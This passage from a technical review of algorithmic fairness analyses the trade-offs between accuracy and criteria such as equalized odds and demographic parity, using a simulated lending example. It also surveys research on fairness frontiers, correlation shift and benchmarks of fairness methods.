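Group 0's region lies entirely inside group 1's, so under equalized odds both groups must have rates that are achievable in group 0. The best such pair is a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3. The lender can bring group 1 to these rates by randomly reversing one in six of that group's decisions, which cuts the number of correct decisions from 400 to 350. Overall accuracy falls to 0.70. In the simulation with known labels, equalized odds requires no loss of accuracy, because a perfect classifier satisfies it.

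Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. The lender can meet it by rejecting one in eight of the people recommended in group 1, and accuracy is then 0.719.

They argue that such criteria shift the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better data. The lender does have an incentive to collect it, since a recommendation as good in group 0 as in group 1 would bring accuracy back to 0.80. But until the lender improves its data, some of the burden falls on group 1's repayers, whose chance of a loan drops from 0.8 to 0.7, while nobody in group 0 gains.

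### The best fair classifier for given features

Hardt and colleagues prove that no classifier can do better than the best derived predictor if the score is the true probability of label 1 given a person's features and group. With a different score, another model might do better. The proof converts any classifier that uses all the features into a derived predictor with the same accuracy and group rates. For each person, the new classifier picks a random other person with the same score and group and uses the original classifier's prediction for that other person. This makes it a derived predictor, because its predictions depend only on score and group. Accuracy and all the group rates stay the same because, among people with the same score and group, features give no further information about the label. The argument works for every fairness measure calculated from labels, groups and predictions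 alone.

For given features, the frontier depends only on how the true probabilities are distributed in each group. For demographic parity, the best rule uses a separate cut-off for each group, with random selection at the cut-off if many people share the same score. Without a fairness requirement, the lender with the four-level score is most accurate when it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5. That means approving levels A to C in group 1 but only level A in group 0, whose lower base rate implies a lower chance of repayment at the same level. Accuracy is then 0.815 and the selection-rate gap is 0.63, wider than a perfect classifier's gap of 0.4. Under exact parity, the cut-offs move to about 0.82 in group 1 and 0.18 in group 0.

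| Exact requirement | Labels known | Four-level score | Recommendation only (0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.815 | 0.800 |
| Demographic parity | 0.800 | 0.722 | 0.703 |
| Equalized odds | 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Hardt and colleagues applied the method to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups. Their lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, so approving a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as rejecting a repayer. They measured profit rather than accuracy:

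| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

If the labels were known, equal opportunity and equalized odds would cost the lender nothing, so the losses of 7.2% and 19.8% come entirely from imperfect scores. The scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and equalized odds prevents the lender from using that extra accuracy.

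Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a lender has to use an estimated score. Hardt and colleagues bound how much this can increase the expected loss. Their bound depends on δ, the largest difference, across all groups, labels and cut-offs, between the share of people above the cut-off under the estimated score and the share under the true score. The best equalized odds predictor derived from the estimated score has an expected loss at most 2√2 × δ higher than the best possible, or about 0.057 higher when δ = 0.02. A nearly correct score therefore gives a loss close to the best possible, but a lender can't calculate δ without the true score.

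### Unfairness from the data and from the algorithm

Wang and colleagues use this kind of limit to separate aleatoric discrimination, which comes from the data, from epistemic discrimination, which comes from the model. They need the frontier for given features in a setting that also allows more than two labels, more than two groups, and rules that don't use the group.

They describe a classifier by its prediction rates in each cell, as in the simulation, and then determine which lists of rates some function of the features could produce. Their answer builds on a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is better than another. The form they use concerns betting games in which a player chooses among several bets whose payoffs depend on a person's label and group. A list of rates is possible if and only if, in every such game, a player who sees only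 the prediction can expect to win no more than a player who sees the features.

There are infinitely many games, so the algorithm adds them one at a time:

1. Find the most accurate list of rates that satisfies the fairness limits and all the games added so far.
2. Search for the game that this list violates most.
3. Add that game as a constraint and return to step 1.

The result approaches the frontier from above. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues allowed up to six bets per game and 20 rounds. After one round, before any information about the features was used, the best accuracy was close to 1 at every permitted equalized odds gap. This is the frontier when labels are known, and it confirms that knowing the labels leaves equalized odds with little effect on accuracy.

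Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm on Adult, COMPAS, a German credit data set and a US survey of high-school students, which they divided into four racial groups and five bands of maths scores. They compared the estimated frontier with five fairness methods, including the derived predictors of Hardt and colleagues. The two strongest were Reduction, which enforces fairness during training, and FairProjection, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities. When these two started from a nearly optimal model, their curves almost touched the frontier. Wang and colleagues conclude that further work on standard data sets has diminishing returns.

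The conclusion holds for a favourable setting in which each model was trained on the entire data set and tested on cases drawn from the same data. This removes the error that comes from applying a model to new people. The experiments show that the methods can come close to the limit when the distribution is known, but they do not show that the methods do so on a few thousand unfamiliar cases.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues made the data worse for one group. In Adult, they erased each of a man's features with a probability of 10% and each of a woman's with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70%, then filled the gaps with the most common value. In COMPAS, they did the same with the data for white and African-American defendants, respectively. No choice of algorithm could make up for the lost information, so the frontier fell further as they erased more, and the accuracy of Reduction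 fell with it.

Describing this part of the discrimination as inherent in the data can mislead, however. The models for the Adult dataset used six features, with age and working hours grouped into ranges. A seventh feature could raise the frontier even if people's incomes stayed the same, so the limit depends on which data someone chose to collect.

The calculation also depends on an estimate of how likely each label and group is, given the features. If every person in a sample had a unique combination of features, the observed frequencies would make every label look certain, and the algorithm would return the frontier for known labels. Grouping feature values into ranges limits this error but discards information, which can make the frontier look too low. Stopping the algorithm early makes the frontier look too high, because some games are missing.

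### FACT for a given model and its critics

The standard version of FACT, the diagnostic by Kim and colleagues, uses only the sizes of the four cells. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting limit on accuracy can be very loose. If the features carry no information about label or group, every cell must have the same prediction rate. On the loan data, accuracy can then be at most 0.50, but standard FACT still allows an accuracy of 1 under equalized odds.

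Kim and colleagues offer a second version for a given model. It adds the parallelograms of Hardt and colleagues as constraints, so it considers only results that random changes to the model's yes-or-no decisions could produce. It also allows a tolerance, whereas the method of Hardt and colleagues requires exact equality. On Adult, the adjusted classifiers had smaller fairness gaps than the original models and similar accuracy, while enforcing exact equalized odds lowered accuracy considerably more. Kim and colleagues report that accuracy starts to fall only at fairness gaps below 0.01 on FACT's own scale. That scale multiplies each difference in rates by the shares of the two cells involved, so 0.01 can correspond to a much larger difference in rates.

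Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) object in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* that trained methods can exceed this frontier. They plotted several methods on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA (a set of celebrity photographs), and some of the curves went beyond FACT's supposed limit.

The four-level score is an example of this. Accuracy is highest when the lender approves levels A to C in group 1 and only level A in group 0, which gives true positive rates of 0.95 and 0.50. FACT starts from these decisions and has no access to the levels. The best point that the two parallelograms share has a true positive rate of 0.655 and a false positive rate of 0.345, so the frontier's accuracy at a gap of zero is 0.655. But a lender who uses the score itself can approve levels A and B in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds exactly with an accuracy of 0.80. Chai and colleagues prove that combining new cut-offs with random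 changes always does better than random changes alone, provided the ROC curves bend downwards, as they should for a well-ordered score.

They also object that a model's parallelograms on the training data differ from those on the test data, so a solution calculated on one may be impossible on the other. Sampling noise alone would make a perfectly fair rule show some gap on the test data.

Chai and colleagues propose a different frontier. They train ordinary models several times and record the best test accuracy overall and within each group. Then, for each permitted level of unfairness, they search for the most accurate list of rates that exceeds none of those accuracies. For equalized odds, the resulting frontier is almost flat, which they take as evidence that the criterion need not reduce accuracy.

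The flatness may instead come from limits that are too weak. In the example where the recommendation is worse in group 0, the recorded accuracies would be 0.8 and 0.7 in the two groups and 0.75 overall. A true positive rate of 0.875 and a false positive rate of 0.375 in both groups would stay within all three limits and satisfy equalized odds, so the method would report no loss. Yet neither group's recommendation can produce those rates, and the actual maximum accuracy under equalized odds is 0.70. A cap on accuracy omits most of the information in an ROC curve about which error rates can occur together.

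Their criticism of Wang and colleagues is more persuasive. The optimal classifier for the features is hard to find, and errors in the estimated probabilities can move the frontier a lot. FACT and the method of Chai and colleagues avoid estimating those probabilities, but the limits they produce either don't hold for other methods or aren't close to what the features allow.

### When more fairness helps nobody

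In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) study how the shape of a frontier depends on the inputs. They measure accuracy by the two groups' error rates and unfairness by the difference between those rates. Inputs are group-balanced if each group's best rule gives that group a lower error rate than it gives the other group, and group-skewed otherwise.

A lender might know nothing about its applicants, not even their group. In the loan data, approving everyone gives error rates of 0.3 in group 1 and 0.7 in group 0, and rejecting everyone gives the reverse. Each group has the lower error rate under the rule that is best for it, so the inputs are balanced. Along the frontier between these two points, one group can gain only if the other loses. Liang and colleagues prove that balanced inputs always produce a frontier of this kind, so with such inputs fairness can never justify a policy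 that makes both groups worse off.

With skewed inputs, the frontier has an extra stretch on which error rates rise but become more equal. For example, with the recommendation that is worse in group 0, the lender's lowest possible error rates are 0.2 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0, and it can equalize them only by making more mistakes in group 1. When a lender can't treat the groups separately, both groups' errors may rise along this stretch. Skew can arise when an institution records data more accurately for one group than for another, as in the experiment with erased features. Liang and colleagues found skew in one of two healthcare data sets they examined.

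They also consider a policymaker who controls the inputs while someone else chooses the most accurate rule. Banning the use of group membership makes every policymaker in their model worse off if and only if the remaining inputs are balanced. For example, if the uninformed lender learns who belongs to which group, it approves all of group 1 and rejects all of group 0, and both error rates are 0.3. But this rule has a selection-rate gap of 1, the largest possible, so a policymaker who cares about demographic parity would be unlikely to consider it an improvement.

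### Adding precision to the requirements

Equal precision is harder to fit into the ROC plot than demographic parity or equalized odds, because precision is a ratio. Jiang and Dobriban handle this by fixing a target precision. Each group's target is then a straight line through the plot's origin, with a slope that depends on the group's base rate. A tolerance widens the line into a wedge. A linear program finds the best rates within the wedges and the groups' ROC regions, and an outer search tries different targets.

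They estimated the ROC curves on a separate set of labelled cases and tested the method on another. On COMPAS, with a tolerance of 0.05 for every criterion, its average accuracy over 50 random splits was 0.01 below that of their oracle, which uses the test labels. On US census income data, the method and the oracle were equally accurate. So estimating the curves reduced accuracy only slightly, and most of the drop from the unadjusted models came from the requirements and the scores.

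Estimation error affected fairness instead. The average difference in precision on the test data was 0.07 on both data sets, above the permitted 0.05. In small samples, the estimated regions may not overlap. Jiang and Dobriban often found no solution at a tolerance of 0.05 when they required both equal precision and equal false omission rates (the share of rejected people who have label 1), and raised the tolerance to 0.10.

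*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) solves the problem exactly for those two criteria. The method needs scores that are calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 80% of the people in each group with a score of 0.8 have label 1. It also needs the share of each group at each score, but no further labels. For each group, it maps the pairs of precision and false omission rate that a decision rule could achieve, then searches for the best pair that all groups share.

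Comparing one group's highest score with the other group's base rate rules out many cases. A rule's precision can't exceed the highest score in the group, and it must exceed the group's base rate if the rule is better than chance. With the recommendation that has rates of 0.8 and 0.2, recommended people in group 0 repay 63% of the time, but any rule better than chance for group 1 has a precision above 70%. The two groups therefore have no pair in common unless the lender gives everyone in a group the same answer.

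The finer score makes a solution possible. The repayment rate is 0.811 at level A in group 0 and 0.189 at level D in group 1, and the best rule has these values as its precision and false omission rate in both groups. Its accuracy is 0.811, just below the maximum of 0.815. But it approves 82% of group 1 and 18% of group 0, and equal precision lowers accuracy so little here only because it leaves the selection rates so far apart.

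Benger and Ligett also found small losses in accuracy on real scores. In US credit data, the most accurate rule had a precision of 0.79 for Black borrowers and 0.91 for white borrowers. Equalizing precision and the false omission rate across the two groups lowered accuracy from 0.882 to 0.868. In Californian census income data, equalizing them between men and women lowered accuracy from 0.8190 to 0.8167.

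In the census experiment, Benger and Ligett calibrated a logistic regression on training data, so its scores were slightly miscalibrated for new people. As a result, the two criteria no longer held exactly, but the average differences between men and women were below 0.005. Having more groups is a harder problem because all the groups' regions must share a point, and adding a group can remove the last shared point even if every score is perfectly calibrated.

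## How trained models compare with the simulated range

Label-group correlation does not limit accuracy under equalized odds when the labels are known. To test whether it matters for trained models, Roh and colleagues trained logistic regression on two synthetic data sets, one with low correlation and one with high. They used the fairness method from their earlier paper *FairBatch* (2021), which keeps the ordinary training algorithm but adjusts the mix of groups in the small batches of data as training proceeds, to reduce the unfairness measured so far. The models trained on the high-correlation data had a worse trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds.

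This confirms that the pattern can occur, but not that correlation causes it. Suppose the correlation changes while the features of the people in each cell stay the same. The true and false positive rates that a score can produce in each group then stay the same too. Exact equalized odds gives both groups one pair of rates, *t* and *f*, so with *b* for the overall base rate

accuracy = *bt* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)

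The equalized odds gap does not include the difference in base rates. With the four-level credit score from the previous section, for example, the lender can reach an accuracy of 0.80 with no gap at either correlation. When the base rates are 0.55 and 0.45, no other rule is more accurate. At the higher correlation, when they are 0.7 and 0.3, the lender keeps this option and can also reach 0.815 if it accepts a gap of 0.45.

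The two data sets probably also differed in how well the features predict the group. In the synthetic data of Roh and colleagues, a person's chance of belonging to group 1 depends on a rotated copy of the two features that predict the label. In another test, they change the correlation by changing the angle of rotation, which also changes how well those two features predict the group. A rule based on features that predict the group tends to make different errors in the two groups. Roh and colleagues do not state how they produced the two data sets for the equalized odds experiment, but if they changed the angle, the features are a more likely cause than the base rates.

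The scoring also contributes, because the largest deviation from the pooled rate rises with correlation even when the gap between groups stays the same.

### When the correlation changes after training

Roh and colleagues ran the original simulation mainly to study correlation shift, a difference in label-group correlation between the data a model learns from and the data it is later used on. When they took a few classifiers from the frontier of the high-correlation data and scored them on the low-correlation data, the classifiers were no longer on the frontier.

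The loan data show why. A lender can reach exact demographic parity there, with an accuracy of 0.80, by approving 3/7 of group 1's repayers, all of group 0's repayers and no defaulters. Now let the base rates move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.55 and 0.45, while the chance of approval in each cell stays fixed:

group 1's selection rate = 0.55 × 3/7 ≈ 0.236

group 0's selection rate = 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

accuracy = 0.5 × (0.236 + 0.45) + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.843

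The classifier now has a gap of 0.21 in favour of group 0. On the new data, a synthetic classifier could have an accuracy of 0.95 with no gap, or an accuracy of 1 with a gap of 0.1. The other parity policies for the loan data, which approve some of group 0's defaulters, end up at the same point.

A rise in correlation makes a fair classifier undercorrect, whereas a fall makes it overcorrect and lose accuracy unnecessarily. For example, a classifier built for exact parity at base rates of 0.55 and 0.45 could approve 9/11 of group 1's repayers, all of group 0's and no defaulters. If the base rates then move to 0.7 and 0.3, its accuracy is 0.936 and its gap is 0.27. The classifier is now unfair but still on the frontier, since no classifier with that gap is more accurate.

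Both cases follow from a general rule. If one group's base rate rises by as much as the other's falls, then

change in signed gap = change in *d* × average of (*t* − *f*) over the two groups

where *d* is the difference in base rates and *t* and *f* are each group's true and false positive rates. For the first classifier above, this is −0.3 × (3/7 + 1)/2, or −0.21.

All of this assumes that the four cell probabilities stay fixed. For a trained model, they do if the cells change in size but the people in each one have the same features as before. A recession could change them by making applicants with excellent credit histories default. The model would still approve these applicants, so its false positive rate would rise.

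### Resampling the training data

Roh and colleagues propose to correct for a shift before training. Their method needs the labels and groups of some people from the new data, but not their features:

1. Estimate the new difference in base rates from that sample.
2. Find new cell sizes that have this difference and are as close as possible to the old ones, measured by the sum of squared changes. The overall base rate and the group sizes may move a little.
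3. Draw training data from the old data in those proportions.
4. Train on the result with any fairness method.

To prepare the loan data for a difference of 0.1, step 2 would shrink each cell of 350 people to 275 and enlarge each cell of 150 to 225. In training, each person in a large cell would then count as 0.79 of a person, and each person in a small cell as 1.5. For step 1, 876 people per group are provably enough to estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% probability.

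The method was tested with logistic regression and five random seeds. The synthetic training data had 2,000 people and a difference in base rates of 0.359, and the test data had half that difference. The COMPAS test, with 5,278 defendants and gender as the group, also halved the difference. Both tests used data built by resampling people within each cell, which keeps the cell probabilities roughly fixed. The third test was more demanding because the features had shifted too. It used Adult, collected in the 1990s, for training and ACSIncome, a similar data set from the 2010s, for testing. The estimate of the new difference in base rates, based on 1,000 people, was 0.140, compared with a true difference of 0.147.

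These are the results for FairBatch with demographic parity. Each entry gives accuracy, then the largest deviation from the overall selection rate.

| Test | FairBatch alone | With resampling | Trained on the test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.821, 0.048 | 0.836, 0.003 | 0.838, 0.003 |
| COMPAS | 0.647, 0.038 | 0.648, 0.027 | 0.659, 0.012 |
| Adult to ACSIncome | 0.643, 0.128 | 0.694, 0.068 | 0.704, 0.044 |

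On the synthetic data, resampling recovered nearly everything lost to the shift. The improvement on COMPAS is weak evidence, because FairBatch's unfairness there varied by 0.013 between seeds. On ACSIncome, resampling closed most of the gap to a model trained on the new data, even though the features had changed. With the two other fairness methods tested on this data, the deviation fell from 0.104 to 0.079 and from 0.137 to 0.051, though the last figure varied a lot between seeds.

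Arithmetic explains most of the damage on the synthetic data. If groups and labels split evenly and FairBatch achieved parity on its training data, an accuracy of 0.821 implies that *t* − *f* averages about 0.69. The general rule then predicts a deviation of 0.06 when the difference in base rates halves, and 0.11 when it falls to a tenth. Roh and colleagues measured 0.048 and 0.108. They also raised the test correlation to as much as 150% of the training correlation, where FairBatch alone could not reach high fairness. Adding resampling made high fairness possible but lowered accuracy somewhat, as expected when the model had undercorrected.

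The method depends on a reasonable estimate of the shift. In one synthetic test, the true difference was 60% of the training value. Resampling improved accuracy with every estimate given to the algorithm, from 10% to 70%, but improved fairness only with estimates above 30%.

### Features are the tighter limit

The same tests show how far trained models fall short of the frontier that is achievable when the labels are known. In the synthetic test data, the groups' base rates differ by 0.18, so if the groups are equal in size, the best possible accuracy under exact parity is 0.91. The best trained model with almost no parity gap reached 0.838.

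Most of the shortfall comes from the features and the linear model rather than from fairness. Ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.865 on this data, 0.135 below a perfect classifier. Requiring parity lowered its accuracy by another 0.027. A perfect classifier would lose more, 0.09, even though the trained model started with a wider gap between the groups, about 0.35.

Brzezinski and colleagues drew subsets of about 1,100 people from Adult, each with the same base rate for men and women. Because the base rates were equal, a synthetic classifier could be perfectly accurate with every gap at zero. Random forest, the strongest of their six learners when the labels split evenly, was right about 83% of the time.

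That experiment tested whether properties found by counting confusion matrices reappear in trained models. It varied either the share of high earners or the share of women from 1% to 99%, kept the other at 50%, and repeated each test 50 times with a new random split. The learners, all with default settings, were nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, a decision tree, logistic regression, random forest and a small neural network.

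The main properties reappeared in the trained models. As the share of high earners changed, the six gaps had the same order of stability as in the counts, and the true positive rate gap again became erratic when there were few high earners. Changing the share of women made much less difference.

Some of this follows from the size of the test sets. If 1% of 1,100 people are high earners and a third of the data is used for testing, the test set has about four high earners, two of each sex. The true positive rate gap can then be only 0, 0.5 or 1 in either direction. Trained models can also look fair by predicting a low income for everyone, which gives a true positive rate of zero for both sexes and so no gap. This is rare in a count with equal weights, but trained models came close to it. At 1% high earners, random forest found only 3% of them and logistic regression 4%.

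### A thousand models per data set

Cruz and Hardt (2023) ran the largest training benchmark on equalized odds in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They used five data sets from a US census survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million people, to predict income, commuting time, health insurance, moves and employment. The groups were four racial categories. They combined four ordinary learners with five fairness methods in 20 ways, including the learners alone, and trained each combination 50 times with different random settings. This produced 1,000 models per data set and, with additional experiments, 11,000 models in total.

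Cruz and Hardt wanted to know whether newer methods improve on postprocessing, which Hardt and colleagues had proposed and which sets a separate cut-off for each group. They argue that two errors had made postprocessing look worse than it is. Researchers had compared exact equality under postprocessing with approximate equality under other methods, and they had compared methods built on models of different quality.

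They fixed the first error with a linear program that finds the best cut-offs for any permitted gap. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which resets a fair model's cut-offs to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose one lender approves levels A and B of the four-level score in both groups, with an accuracy of 0.80 and no equalized odds gap. A rival using a different score has an accuracy of 0.81 and a gap of 0.45, so neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing the first lender's model raises its accuracy to 0.815, which shows that its score is more accurate and that the rival's advantage came only from ignoring fairness.

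On each data set, the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing was postprocessed for a series of permitted gaps. The resulting curve matched or beat all 1,000 models on new test data, to within the 95% confidence intervals. On all five data sets, the chosen model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. On three of them, its training had also included a fairness method, so such methods can help by producing a more accurate score.

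This result comes closest to an observed frontier for given features. The models spread widely over the plot of accuracy against unfairness, as random synthetic classifiers do, but one good score was enough to trace the edge. If the labels were known, that edge would include an accuracy of 1 at zero gap. With no limit on the gap, the highest accuracy of any model ranged from 0.713 for commuting time to 0.831 for employment.

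In the shift experiment on ACSIncome, Roh and colleagues call 0.704, the accuracy of FairBatch trained on the test distribution, an upper bound. With a base-rate difference of 0.147, the benchmark's accuracy ceiling under exact parity is at least 0.926, whatever the group sizes. Cruz and Hardt reached 0.821 on ACSIncome using gradient boosting with no fairness requirement. So 0.704 is a limit for one method with one set of features, and a better learner might well exceed it.

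The equalized odds gap also depends on how many groups are compared. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 across four racial groups but 0.16 when Cruz and Hardt kept only white and Black people. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups, so for the same predictions, adding groups can raise it but not lower it.

Their conclusion is strongest for large tables of data, where ordinary training gives scores close to the true probabilities. On a medical survey of 49,075 people, the confidence intervals were much wider, and they did not test images or text. They also cite constructed examples in which postprocessing is not the best method. Using separate cut-offs requires the lender to know each applicant's group when deciding, whereas many other methods need the group only during training.

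Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers, including two that never use the group, on four data sets with sex as the sensitive attribute. Four of them, including one that never uses the group, did well on every data set, though the best choice varied. However, their fairness score averages the signed differences between groups in true and false positive rates, which can cancel out. If group 1 has true and false positive rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and group 0 has rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the score is zero although both rates differ by 0.3. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of equalized odds than a small gap in Cruz and Hardt's benchmark.

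### How large the trade-off is in practice

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. After training the models, they adjusted the selection, which made it much fairer with little or no loss of accuracy.

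The choice of criterion is part of the explanation. Suppose a lender can approve only 100 people from the loan data, wants as many repayers as possible among them, and must approve the same share of repayers in each group. If it knows the labels, it can pick 70 repayers from group 1 and 30 from group 0, so everyone it approves will repay. If it has only the four-level score and ignores the fairness requirement, it does best by approving 100 people from level A in group 1, of whom about 96 will repay. To equalize true positive rates, it must approve about 66 people from group 1 and 34 from group 0, of whom about 91 will repay. The base rates allow fairness to improve without making selection less accurate, but whether a real programme achieves this depends on how well its scores identify the people most in need in each group.

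*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) later compared training methods for image models on seven data sets. Ordinary training with well-chosen settings often matched the specialized fairness methods, and no fairness method was best on all the data sets. Randomly altering the training images, a standard way to improve accuracy, raised both accuracy and fairness on several data sets. On those data sets, the models trained without the alterations were therefore not yet on the frontier for their features.

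On tabular data, improving fairness seems to bring larger losses. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight fairness methods and found a zero-sum pattern, in which gains for one group came with corresponding losses for another. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers a newer kind of model, a network that learns from many tables and can then make predictions on an unfamiliar one. The table shows results averaged over 12 tasks for four versions of a fair model and for TabPFN v2.5, an ordinary model of this kind.

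| Version | Change in accuracy | Change in AUC | Improvement in demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairTFM-0.1 | −5.0% | −5.6% | 46.4% |
| FairTFM-0.7 | −5.2% | −3.0% | 49.5% |
| FairTFM-10 | −7.4% | −5.8% | 78.4% |
| FairTFM-25 | −10.7% | −11.0% | 88.7% |

Towards the end, accuracy falls more for each point of fairness gained. Between the second and third versions, fairness improves by 29 percentage points and accuracy falls by 2.2 points. Between the third and fourth, fairness improves by 10 points and accuracy falls by 3.3. Menon and Williamson's theory predicts this pattern for the best possible classifiers. The first 5% is harder to interpret. The first version has a lower AUC than the second, meaning it ranks people less well, so part of its loss probably comes from a weaker score. Cruz and Hardt describe this problem of unequal base models, and unprocessing all four versions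 would help to separate the two causes.

Language models can also classify people if the prompt describes each person's features in words. As with any other model, their results cannot fall outside the simulated region, but outside knowledge about how features relate to the label could bring those results closer to its edge.

Training a fair classifier on a language model's predictions has so far helped mainly where data are scarce. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) asked a language model to predict both the label and the group, and trained a fair classifier on its answers. On Adult, with Llama 3.1 models, this worked better than training on the original 97 columns when there were very few training examples. With more examples, the original columns did better. With many, a classifier trained on the language model's internal representation of each person did better than both. Llama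 3.1 dates from 2024, so the number of examples at which each approach does best may be different for current models.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares ways of making predictions fairer. Methods for language models mostly change the prompt's wording or worked examples, while conventional methods change the training data, the training objective or the final predictions. The conventional methods did consistently better on real tabular data. Postprocessing, which changes the final predictions, directly alters the four shares that determine group fairness, while rewording the prompt affects them only indirectly.

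### When the labels are wrong

If the recorded labels are biased, the measured trade-off can vanish or even reverse.

Suppose the loan records are right for group 1, but 100 of the 350 people in group 0 whom the lender recorded as defaulters did in fact repay. Group 0's true base rate is then 0.5 instead of 0.3. Three classifiers compare as follows:

| Classifier | Selection-rate gap | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
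|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all recorded repayers | 0.4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Approves all true repayers | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Approves all recorded repayers and 100 random recorded defaulters in group 0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.857 |

Moving from the first classifier to the second halves the gap on both the recorded and the true labels. Accuracy falls by 10 points on the recorded labels but rises by 10 points on the true ones. The second classifier also satisfies equalized odds exactly on the true labels, although on the recorded labels its false positive rate is 0.29 in group 0 and zero in group 1.

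The third classifier shows why fairness methods do not always help when labels are biased. It has the same accuracy and fairness as the second when measured against the recorded labels, but it is less accurate than the first when measured against the true outcomes, because most of the additional people it approves really did default. To gain accuracy, a model needs features that help identify the people with wrong labels. Random approvals would help only if more than half of group 0's recorded defaulters had actually repaid.

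Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, studied this question with controlled amounts of bias. When they scored models against unbiased labels, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared, and in some cases the two improved together. Outside a simulation, less biased labels are hard to find. ABCFair, a benchmark for fairness methods, includes data sets with both a biased label and a less biased one, so researchers can train models on the first and score them on the second.

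Some of the most popular data sets lack such a second label and have well-known faults. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement bias in it, as well as features that give away the label. They also left out the German credit data, which has only 1,000 people, dates from 1973 to 1975 and does not record sex reliably. Results on either data set, including the COMPAS results above, are therefore weaker evidence about real decisions than their decimal precision suggests.

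Errors in the recorded group also matter. In a preliminary test, Roh and colleagues randomly switched the group of some people in the synthetic training data. When the share switched rose from 10% to 50%, FairBatch's largest deviation from the overall selection rate rose from 0.087 to 0.250. Accuracy also rose, from 0.818 to 0.883, so a plot of accuracy alone would have made the added errors look like an improvement.
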